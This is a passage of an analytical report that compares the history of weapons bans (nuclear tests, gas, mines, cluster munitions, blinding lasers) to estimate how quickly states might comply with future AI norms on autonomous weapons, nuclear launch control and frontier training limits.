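| Breaches visible from outside | yes | yes, except small ones | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Main possessors joined | most | most signed | no | no | yes | most |
| Fear of retaliation in kind | between the superpowers | among the older nuclear powers | no | no | no | between the European powers |
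| Possessors felt secure | no | mostly | mostly | mostly | mostly | no |
| What the rule covers | an act | an act | act and stock | act and stock | a stock | an act |
| Forum | three governments | consensus, then a majority vote | coalition | coalition | consensus | large conference |

### Substitutes and visible breaches

A substitute lets a government obey a rule and still get most of what it wanted from the forbidden act. All five states that gave up testing in the atmosphere had already tested underground, and France and China stopped only after they had learned to test well underground. Substitutes also help explain why states responded differently to the same norm. Britain had guided bombs when it gave up cluster munitions, whereas the Pentagon dropped its 2019 deadline for phasing out its older cluster munitions because it had no replacement ready. India and Pakistan are the main exception,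 since each stopped nuclear testing after a single round in 1998 without a simulation programme to replace the tests.

The slow destruction of chemical weapons is not really an exception either. The United States and Russia had already stopped making gas, and the delay came from taking old shells apart.

Military value alone predicts the lag less well than whether a legal alternative can replace the weapon. The American Joint Chiefs valued atmospheric tests enough to oppose giving them up, yet the norm against them has the shortest lag because underground tests could replace them. A forecaster should therefore ask what a weapon does that the best legal alternative cannot.

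The two norms that are easiest to monitor also have the shortest lags, even though better detection tends to lengthen a measured lag. Debris from an atmospheric explosion crosses borders, and seismic stations recorded all six North Korean tests. Cluster munitions are the exception. Their casings and unexploded bomblets lie in plain sight, but Russia has kept firing them and denying it. Exposure seems to restrain a government only when someone can respond in a way that hurts it. For example, a state that resumed nuclear testing could expect its rivals to resume as well.

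### Retaliation, security and the main possessors

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argue that armies hold back in wartime because they fear reprisals, not condemnation. They cite Hitler, who at first refrained from bombing British cities because Britain could respond in kind. That restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated. Their account fits both the European armies' restraint over gas in the Second World War and later gas attacks, whose victims could barely respond in kind.

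Fear of retaliation does little to limit the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine, where both armies have and use them. This is probably because the threat of retaliation can preserve existing restraint but gives neither side a reason to stop first. That threat kept gas off European battlefields from 1939 to 1945, but it helps to keep cluster munitions in use in Ukraine because an army that stopped alone would still face them and could not respond in kind.

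How secure states are explains why they change their position on a norm better than it explains why they follow some norms faster than others. The five states that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty are all near Russia, and they did so after it invaded Ukraine. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to end atmospheric tests only nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, when neither could have felt safe. That ban set the same limit for both and let them keep testing underground. Finland is in a different position with mines, because Russia would be the attacker and has not given them up.

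Participation by a weapon's main possessors looks closer to necessary for compliance than sufficient. The main users of mines and cluster munitions stayed outside those norms, and the wait for compliance continues for both. Of the four norms that most possessors joined, the wait has ended for two. The gas ban fits worst, since Italy, Egypt, Iraq and Syria were all parties when they used gas. Governments also tend to join once they are ready to stop, so participation is partly a result of the compliance it is supposed to predict.

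### Stopping an act or destroying a stock

A government can stop testing overnight, which helps explain why states followed the test bans quickly. It can also resume just as quickly. The ban on using gas fits this explanation least well. The 1925 Protocol banned only the use of gas and left stocks legal, and states returned to using it after decades of restraint.

Scharre and Lamberth prefer bans on possession for this reason. They think restraint in the world wars would have been easier if armies had not held gas, submarines and bombers when the fighting began. The mine treaty partly supports this view, since the mines Ukraine is reported to have used in 2022 were of a type it should already have destroyed. Finland had destroyed its mines, and in October 2026, nine months after it left the treaty, it was still trying to acquire new ones. Destroying stockpiles takes a long time, but it also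 delays a government that later decides it wants the weapon back.

### Fast treaties

How quickly a treaty enters into force is a poor guide to how soon states stop. The mine and cluster munitions treaties both entered into force within two years of opening for signature, but some states still don't follow those norms. The comprehensive test ban is not in force after 30 years, but all states had stopped testing after 21. Only the 1963 treaty, which needed just three ratifications, both entered into force quickly and was followed quickly.

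Coalitions of willing states concluded the landmine and cluster munition treaties quickly because opponents had no veto. The parties destroyed large stocks, but the heaviest users of both weapons did not join, so the delay in getting all states to follow these norms continued.

Campaigners did not necessarily choose the wrong forum, because the realistic alternative was a weak text. Scharre and Lamberth call the CCW's earlier rules on mines and incendiary weapons "a miserable failure". The choice of forum mainly determines which states a treaty includes and how much it requires of them.

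### What six cases cannot show

Visibility is the only predictor that scores a plain "yes", or close to it, for both test bans and for no other norm. With six cases, that could easily be luck. Suppose a worthless predictor marks two of the six norms at random. There are 15 possible pairs, so it would pick the two test bans one time in 15. If eight such predictors are independent, the chance that at least one picks them is

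1 − (14/15)⁸ ≈ 0.42

or about two in five. The real predictors are not independent, since visible breaches, for example, make retaliation easier. The scores also come from people who already know how each case turned out, and who may see a substitute more readily where a state did stop.

The two fast norms are hardly separate cases, because they concern the same weapon and many of the same governments. Any feature peculiar to nuclear testing would be common to both. Besides visibility, the most obvious explanation is the small number of states able to break the rule. Eight states have announced nuclear tests, whereas 51 have produced antipersonnel mines and an estimated 25 were developing chemical weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Scharre and Lamberth include the number of states in their criteria, since an agreement is easier to keep when few countries have to cooperate. The effect of visibility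 cannot be separated from the effect of having few possible violators on this record.

Changes of government may also have helped. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can enable arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. France announced the end of its atmospheric tests within weeks of a new president taking office, and inspectors found Syria's hidden weapons only after Assad fell. But other governments changed without changing policy, and the six norms don't provide a fair count of those cases.

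The ranking of the predictors also depends on which norms are included. Scharre and Lamberth list 44 historical attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions ban. They include failures such as the church's 1139 ban on crossbows and the 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities. Adding more failures could change the ranking, and adding submarine warfare alone would change it. A torpedoed ship is a highly visible breach, yet the rules protecting merchant crews collapsed in the Second World War.

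### Legro: strong norms and military habits

In his 1997 comparison of gas, submarine warfare and city bombing in the Second World War, Legro rated the strength of a norm by its specificity (how exactly it defines what is forbidden), durability (how long it has lasted and how well it has survived violations) and concordance (how widely governments accept it). By this measure the submarine rules were strong. They required a submarine's crew to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, and the main naval powers had accepted them by 1936. The gas ban was vaguer, and many of its parties had reserved the right to retaliate. But submarine crews soon broke the rules, while the European armies did not use gas on the battlefield.

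Legro found a better explanation in military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about how it should fight. Armies that thought of gas as a nuisance were slow to prepare for it, whereas the German navy had long seen the submarine as a weapon against trade.

Durability and concordance explain the lags no better across the six norms. The norm against using gas is the oldest but has the longest lag, and the lag for the Chemical Weapons Convention's norm has not ended, although all but four states have joined. Specificity explains somewhat more, since disputes over tear gas grew out of the 1925 Protocol's loose wording. Legro's alternative, military culture, helps explain the case of mines, which Finnish planners had long built into the defence of their border. It does not explain the case of nuclear tests, because the American military opposed a halt in 1954 and wanted exceptions in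 1963 and 1993, but political leaders overruled or bargained with their generals in each of the agreements that followed. Culture probably matters more for weapons that commanders use in the field than for tests that need a president's approval.

### Coe and Vaynman: the danger of being inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals arm at great cost when an agreement to limit arms could leave both better off. They argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could prove its good faith by admitting enough inspectors. But inspectors also learn things that would help an enemy. A deal must make one side's arming visible enough to reassure the other, without exposing so much that the other would profit from attacking or arming.

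In their model, an agreement without inspectors can hold if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

As before, δ is the weight of the next period. λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that outsiders detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what a cheat gains from the new weapon compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

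With invented values of δ = 0.95, S = 5, G = 10 and k = 0.2, outsiders need a 6 per cent chance of detecting secret arming if it has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, they need about a 37 per cent chance of detecting it. If spies and satellites cannot provide the required chance of detection, the deal needs inspectors, and the state may judge them too dangerous to admit.

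Three arms races, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, supply the evidence.

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction for years, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks were.
- In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams.
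- The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspecting "anytime, anywhere" in the early 1980s. They settled in 1987 for narrower visits, with a sensor at a missile plant that could recognise a forbidden missile without revealing the design of legal ones.

The history of the nuclear test bans fits Coe and Vaynman's model closely. Khrushchev refused the inspections that an underground ban seemed to need but accepted an atmospheric ban that needed none. The model may explain why visibility goes with success, since it lets rivals reach a bargain without the kind of checking they fear. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that agreement is also difficult because states don't want to limit valuable civilian uses of a technology.

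The theory fits the mine and cluster munitions treaties less well, since neither has a standing inspectorate and more than a hundred states joined each of them. Their members were not mainly trading restraint with an enemy. Britain, for example, gave up cluster munitions without asking Russia for anything in return. The theory is also better at explaining whether rivals reach a deal than how states outside the deal behave.

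### Scharre and Lamberth: value, horror and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth say a ban's success depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. In deciding whether they want a ban, states weigh the weapon's military value against its horror, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of instability. Feasibility depends on a clear rule, the ability of armies to comply, some way to check compliance, and the number of states that must cooperate. They add that bans build on earlier bans, as the one on cluster munitions built on the one on mines. They draw on the lawyers Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both rank a weapon's effectiveness as perhaps the most important factor.

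The cases support the priority Scharre and Lamberth give to military value, provided that it means value beyond the available substitutes. A weapon's horror is a poor predictor of how quickly states follow a norm against it. Poison has repelled people since antiquity, yet the gas norm has the longest lag of the six. Scharre and Lamberth observe that nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas but too useful for their owners to give up. The comprehensive test ban fits their view that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success.

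They also find that total bans do better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, because everyone can recognise the line. The 1963 treaty has the shortest lag even though it allowed underground nuclear tests. Its line was still clear, and the only hard case was a test that leaked debris, so a clear line may matter more than a total ban.

Scharre and Lamberth's measure of success is too coarse to rank the norms. They rate those on nuclear tests, mines and cluster munitions, and the 1993 chemical convention, all as "generally successful, with some exceptions". Such ratings can also go out of date quickly. In October 2022 they cited a Human Rights Watch finding that no credible information showed Ukrainian forces using antipersonnel mines. Three months later Human Rights Watch reported Ukrainian use of these mines at Izium.

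### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW's parties met in Vienna, failed to agree on mines, and adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Both decisions needed consensus among the same governments at the same conference, so the forum cannot explain why only one succeeded. The weapons differed in that armies had millions of mines and relied on them, while no army had yet deployed a blinding laser. The United States had, however, worked on laser weapons since the 1970s and resisted restrictions until late 1995.

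Scharre and Lamberth report that no military has fielded the banned blinding lasers. By the measure used for the other norms, that makes the lag zero for all states. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) presented the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies acquire them. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) supported new rules on autonomous weapons but replied that the comparison ignored crucial differences between the two technologies.

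One objection to the model is that states gave up very little by banning blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth disagree in part, since they think such a laser would have military value and that many armies could build one. But the protocol still allows "dazzlers", lasers that blind soldiers temporarily, and armies can also use guns against them. The laser ban is further evidence that substitutes matter. It is also evidence against the need for breaches to be visible, because whether a laser is banned depends on what its designers intended, which outsiders can rarely observe.

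In 1899, governments renounced gas shells before any army owned them, but banning the weapon early was not enough. The declaration banned a delivery method, whereas the protocol on blinding lasers defines the banned weapon by its purpose, which new technology is less likely to get around. Armies would probably have broken a better-drafted rule too, since they openly broke the 1899 one once gas seemed likely to help them out of the trenches. No army has yet had a comparable reason to want a laser that permanently blinds people.

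## What the record implies for the timing of AI norms

A forecast of when states will follow AI norms can start from similar past cases and then adjust for what is different about AI. The six weapons norms are the closest cases with a long enough record. They support only a rough estimate, and small changes in which cases count as finished shift it a good deal.

### A survival curve for six norms

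Two of the six all-states lags have ended, and the other four are still open. In 1958 the American statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to estimate durations from a mixture of finished and unfinished cases:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

S(t) is the estimated share of norms whose lag is still running t years after adoption. The formula has one bracket for each point, up to year t, at which a lag ended. In each bracket, d is the number of lags that ended at that point and n is the number that had lasted at least that long. An open case counts towards n only up to its present length.

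| Years after adoption | What happens | Lags that lasted this long (n) | Share still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | the lag for atmospheric tests ends | 6 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| 18 | cluster munitions drop out, unfinished | 5 | 0.833 |
| 21 | the lag for all nuclear tests ends | 4 | 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.625 |
| 28, 34 and 99 | mines, chemical stocks and the use of gas drop out, unfinished | 3, 2, 1 | 0.625 |

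By this estimate, about 17 per cent of lags end within 20 years and 37.5 per cent within 25. The share of lags still running never falls to one half, so the six cases give no median.

The result depends on a few debatable choices.

| Version | Lag ended within 20 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 17% | 37.5% |
| All states, with the 1996 test ban still open | 17% | 17% |
| All states, with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a seventh case | 29% | 46% |
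| Parties only | 50% | 50% |
| Parties only, if Mali proves responsible for the 2026 cluster strikes | 33% | 33% |
| Parties only, counting only mine use that a state has admitted | 67% | 67% |

There are good reasons to treat the 1996 nuclear test ban as an open case. Compliance once looked complete, before North Korea's first test, and the United States is now preparing for possible new tests. Confirmation of the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 would matter less, because it would lengthen the second step from 21 years to 24 and leave the 25-year figure unchanged.

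The method also assumes that cluster munitions, which drop out of the calculation at 18 years, have the same prospects as the older norms. Five governments used them in the year to mid-2026, so their lag will probably pass 21 years. If it does, n at 21 years rises from four to five, and the 25-year figure falls to 33 per cent.

Three of the six lags for parties are zero, and the other three have not ended after at least 28 years. Parties have therefore tended either to follow a norm from the beginning or to go decades without following it.

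The usual 95 per cent interval around the 37.5 per cent figure runs from about 11 to 86 per cent, and even that treats the six norms as independent. They are closer to three pairs, since two concern nuclear tests, two concern gas, and many of the same campaigners and governments worked on both mines and cluster munitions. The estimate of zero for the first 16 years also results from having so few cases. A cruder method divides the two endings by the six lags' combined length of 217 years, which gives a rate of 0.9 per cent a year. At that rate, 9 per cent of lags would end within ten years and 21 per cent within 25.

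All six norms also reached a treaty. Proposed bans that governments discussed and dropped have no adoption date, so they cannot appear in the curve. This makes the estimate too optimistic for any norm still under discussion.

### Before the clock starts

No AI norm has been adopted. The CCW's parties could adopt a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028 at the earliest. A lag of 17 or 21 years from that date would end in 2045 or 2049, and the five-year rule would delay confirmation until 2050 or 2054.

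The wait before adoption has varied even more than the lag after it. States adopted the cluster munitions treaty within two years of the failed Geneva conference of 2006, and the mine treaty five years after campaigners founded their coalition. The ban on atmospheric tests came nine years after Nehru's speech, and the ban on all tests 42 years after it. The 1992 text on chemical weapons came 12 years after the first working group, and the Geneva Protocol 26 years after the Hague declaration on gas. The median wait is about ten years. For autonomous weapons, the wait will reach 15 years in 2028, counting from the campaign's launch in 2013.

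A forecast for a calendar date has to multiply the chance that states adopt a binding text by the chance that its lag ends in time. The CCW can adopt a protocol only if Russia and the United States allow it, which seems no more than 5 per cent likely by the end of 2030. A coalition of willing states could write a treaty elsewhere, as with landmines, and perhaps has a 20 per cent chance of finishing one by then. Together these routes give roughly a one in four chance of a binding text. Multiplying that by the curve's 37.5 per cent chance that the lag ends within 25 years gives about 9 per cent.

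Frontier AI is further behind, because no governments are negotiating limits on it. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in November that they planned to use the dialogue to share methods of testing models. These steps resemble the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 more than that summer's test ban, because they help two rivals talk during a crisis without either giving anything up.

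American experts disagree about whether the US-China AI dialogue should seek limits on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Brookings questions treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation of that kind. If Brookings is right, the talks could achieve their aims without ever starting the process of setting a limit.

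### What forecasters expect

A forecast from 2023 put the wait for an American-Chinese agreement on dangerous AI training at about four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight. The four years start when officials and the public in both countries become alarmed enough to consider drastic measures, and end with a signed text. The starting point was a weighted average of how long past negotiations took:

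0.1 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 4.5 years

The terms in the average cover, in order, American-Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, the first treaties on each main category of nuclear weapon, nuclear safeguards agreements with richer states, all multilateral agreements since 1945, and multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed. The forecaster then shortened the average slightly, mainly because they expected frightened leaders to hurry.

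The four years apply only if serious negotiations begin, which the forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance even after a shared alarm and a determined campaign by advocates. The averages also leave out talks that failed, just as the survival curve leaves out norms without a treaty. The forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that states would mostly follow the agreement within six months of signing. Among the treaties behind the six norms, only the 1963 test ban entered into force that quickly.

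Shocks have sometimes shortened the wait. The Cuban missile crisis clearly helped American-Soviet nuclear talks. The hotline and the test ban followed within nine months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump should approach AI talks with China*, which also says the talks had produced nothing substantive before the crisis. That overlooks the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which both governments renounced nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Other shocks took longer to produce a treaty. The cluster munitions text came 21 months after the war in Lebanon, the chemical weapons convention four and a half years after Halabja, and the atmospheric test ban more than nine years after the Bravo accident.

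The four intervals average about four years, which matches the 2023 forecast. The match is weak evidence for the forecast, because the average includes only shocks that were followed by a treaty. So far no treaty has followed the strike on the school in Minab. When UN members met for three days in 2026 to discuss military AI, the United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

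Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has several questions about AI agreements.

| Event | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US signs a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 | 48 | October 2025 | 5% |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | 144 | June 2026 | 9% |
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030 | 110 | June 2026 | 5% |
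| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development before 2030 | 26 | October 2025 | 26% |
| The US and China are both parties to such a treaty by 2030 | 22 | October 2025 | 16% |

Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. A treaty that only monitors AI development would satisfy the fourth question but not the Metaculus question about limiting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The last two rows, from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, suggest that forecasters expect a gap between signing and ratifying, though each figure comes from only a couple of dozen people.

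The forecasts have become more pessimistic. The first row comes from Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition* (2021), which stood at 11 per cent in December 2024. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35 per cent chance in late 2024 that such a treaty would be signed before 2030.

All these figures predate the agreement on a dialogue in September 2026 and the November summit in Shenzhen. Those meetings might justify raising the chance of a monitoring agreement by a few percentage points, but they give little reason to raise the chance of a limit, which neither government has proposed.

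Forecasters also expect lethal autonomous weapons to arrive before most states could ban them. In August 2025, 17 forecasters on Metaculus gave May 2031 as the median date for a G20 state to field lethal AI weapons that need no human approval to attack, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and July 2037. On the median forecast, a protocol adopted in 2028 would leave about three years to establish a ban before a major army had such weapons to give up. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded when adopted at that stage, but the 1899 declaration on gas shells failed.

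### Reasons to expect faster change

Few developers can train a frontier model, and most of them are in the United States or China. Those two governments could therefore agree on most of the rules between themselves, as three governments did for the 1963 test ban. Few states were able to break either of the two test bans, which was one of the features that distinguished them from the slower norms. This argument does not apply to autonomous weapons, because dozens of states can buy the drone, camera and small processor needed to build one.

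Frontier training also needs large numbers of advanced chips, which are easier to count than software. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, and training typically achieves well under half of that. At 40 per cent, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days. A site of that size needs a large building and its own power supply, which could be detected from satellite images and electricity records.

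Chips give the United States commercial leverage too. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In principle, Washington could offer better chips in return for inspections. Hoffman's team found that treaties consistently worked in only two fields, trade and finance, and AI companies need foreign customers and investors more than armies do.

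This leverage may not last. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. Each new export restriction gives China another reason to stop depending on American chips, and if it no longer needs them, the United States cannot influence it by offering more.

The Center for American Progress, a policy institute in Washington, describes a letter in which people building frontier AI models ask the United States to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. The letter may make limits on AI more respectable, as 15 retired American commanders did for the mine ban when they endorsed it in 1996. But it does not define the mechanisms, and negotiators of the nuclear test bans agreed on the aim years before they agreed on inspections.

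### Reasons to expect slower change

The most important reason is military value. Across the six norms, states seem to conform sooner when a legal substitute can do most of what the forbidden weapon does. A jammed drone has no equally cheap substitute for autonomous terminal guidance, except perhaps a fibre-optic cable to its pilot, which limits its range and can snag. Frontier training is even harder to replace, because a government that gave up the largest models would have to rely on smaller ones, with no assurance that its rival was doing the same.

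Breaches are also easy to hide in software. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters from Metaculus whether the United States and China would build neural networks into essential parts of their nuclear command systems by 2028, such as targeting or the cleaning-up of signals. One forecaster put the chance at 60 per cent for the United States and 70 per cent for China. The same forecaster thought there was a 35 per cent chance that the public would learn of it in the American case, and 15 per cent in the Chinese one:

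United States: 0.60 × 0.35 = 21%
China: 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%

The state more likely to break the norm was only half as likely as the other to appear in the public record as having broken it. Any measurement of how long states take to follow an AI rule would have the same flaw, and the most secretive government would seem to comply best.

AI has many uses besides the forbidden one, which makes inspection more burdensome for both sides. Inspectors who enter a data centre to check the size of a training run could also learn about its customers and methods. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that rivals will refuse such a deal unless outsiders can check it without seeing too much.

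A rule on AI may also stop covering what it was meant to cover. American and Chinese proposals already single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations or more. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a shared threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations as workable if governments review it as algorithms improve. If developers needed only a quarter as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would match one that used to need 6.4 × 10²⁷, well above that range. A fixed limit on computation would therefore miss models as capable as those it once covered, whereas the 1993 convention covers new gases because it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose.

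Rivalry may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile in 1963 as the United States and China are now, and rivalry with China was one of Khrushchev's reasons for signing the test ban. It helped that the ban set back both sides about equally. An AI limit would set back the leader more, and Washington believes it leads. A day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that the administration doesn't want to give up that lead in a deal.

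### Lags measured against AI's pace

METR's November 2026 paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reports that the time horizons of AI models double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Dividing a period in months by 3.6 gives the approximate number of doublings in that period.

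| Period | Doublings | Growth if the pace held |
|---|---|---|
| The CCW's two-year mandate | 6.7 | about 100 times |
| Four years from alarm to agreement | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |
| Five years without a breach, to count a lag as ended | 16.7 | about 100,000 times |

At that pace, public models would manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, by the end of 2028. Nobody can extrapolate as far as the larger figures, since either the trend or the measure would break down first. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, while a drone's performance near Pokrovsk depends on cameras, batteries and jamming as well.

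For limits on frontier training, the lag that matters is that of the few states able to break them, and it would have to be close to zero for the limits to succeed. The mine ban has been useful during a lag of at least 28 years because each government that stopped laying mines spared some people whatever the others did. A cap on training would probably fail if a leading developer ignored it for even two years, because its purpose is to stop anyone from training past it. The parties' curve is therefore a better guide than the 17 and 21 years it took all states to follow the test bans.

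The slower figures remain relevant for autonomous weapons because armies will keep drones for decades, and a rule that protects people from attacks in which machines select the targets would still be worth having in 2045.

### Autonomous weapons

If states adopt a binding ban on some autonomous attacks by 2030, the chance that the all-states lag ends within 25 years is about 15 per cent. The test bans are poor models for it, because they forbid rare events that a head of government approves. Mines, chemical stocks and the use of gas are closer, and none of those three lags ended within 25 years. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for cases with few observations, adds one success and one failure to the record:

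(0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20%

The opposition of Russia, the United States and Israel lowers this figure. Hidden breaches raise it a little, because states can appear to comply while the conduct continues. Combining the figure with the one-in-four chance of a text by 2030 gives an estimate of about 4 per cent for both steps.

States that joined the ban would probably have a much better record, with perhaps a 60 per cent chance of no confirmed breach in the first ten years. Most of them would never have had the weapon.

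The estimate should at least double if an army that uses such drones lets outsiders examine its attack logs, because that would show that a government accepted the rule and that others could check it. If, before a treaty exists, armies routinely use drones that choose human targets and openly acknowledge doing so, the estimate would fall to a few per cent.

### Human control of nuclear launch

The norm that a human must decide on any use of nuclear weapons has advanced fastest, although it exists only as political pledges. China avoided official and direct statements on the subject earlier in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, then joined the United States in the pledge that November. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months before the pledge.

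Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a promise that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that wording, a drone that chose and attacked a truck on its own would not break the promise, because one drone attack is not a major operation. Strikes like those on Iran would not break it either, since people approved the targets.

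If all the nuclear powers, including Russia, pledged to keep the launch decision with a human, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of no confirmed breach within ten years. The lag before compliance would most likely be zero, but that would be almost no evidence that the pledge had changed anyone's conduct. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar point about the 2024 statement, which it calls sensible but not a template for harder agreements that would constrain China's development of AI.

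A wider pledge would be much harder to keep. The forecasters whom Wehsener and colleagues consulted gave a 20 per cent chance that the United States would put neural networks into essential parts of its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. For China they gave 15 per cent. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one publicly known case is

1 − (0.80 × 0.85) = 32%

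If a pledge barred neural networks from those systems, there would therefore be about a one-in-three chance of a known breach by the United States or China. This estimate excludes other countries and any breaches that stayed secret.

The estimate would change most if credible evidence emerged that a nuclear power had handed the launch decision to software in case its leaders were killed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for launching if that happened. By most accounts it left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, and nobody outside Russia can confirm how it works today.

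### Limits on frontier training

The June 2026 forecasts of 5 and 9 per cent are a reasonable guide to whether the United States and China will agree on a limit by the end of the decade. The dialogue that began afterwards might raise the chance to about one in ten. If they sign a limit with inspections, the chance that neither government is caught exceeding it in the first five years is about 60 per cent. That is slightly above the 50 per cent of norms that their parties kept from the start, because each side could respond to cheating by resuming its own training, and neither would sign without some means of checking. The estimate is not higher because the limit would require a large sacrifice, which gives a government more reason to cheat.

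The strictness of the limit would also affect the estimate. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, outlines a draft treaty that would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and cover any cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen such chips fit in two server boxes, which no satellite could find, so inspectors would have to track the chips themselves. A cap at 10²⁶ would be far easier to monitor, but it would forbid much less and become ineffective sooner as algorithms improved.

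The draft would let the United States or China block challenge inspections of its own sites, a weakness the Chemical Weapons Convention avoided. An executive council, at first made up of only those two countries, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Under the chemical convention, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote of the executive council.

An agreement to limit frontier AI also needs conditions for ending the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear which conditions should determine when governments relax the measures. Without them, each side has a reason to leave as soon as it feels ready, as five states left the Mine Ban Treaty once they judged it a handicap. States might be more likely to keep to a cap that expired after a fixed term, though developers could spend the term preparing for its end.

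A trial inspection would be the best reason to raise the 60 per cent estimate. If American inspectors checked the chips in one Chinese data centre, and Chinese inspectors did the same in an American one, both governments would have shown that they could tolerate what Khrushchev refused. The estimate should fall sharply if a developer matched the leading models with a training run far below the proposed threshold, because inspectors could then no longer tell who was breaking the rule by counting chips.
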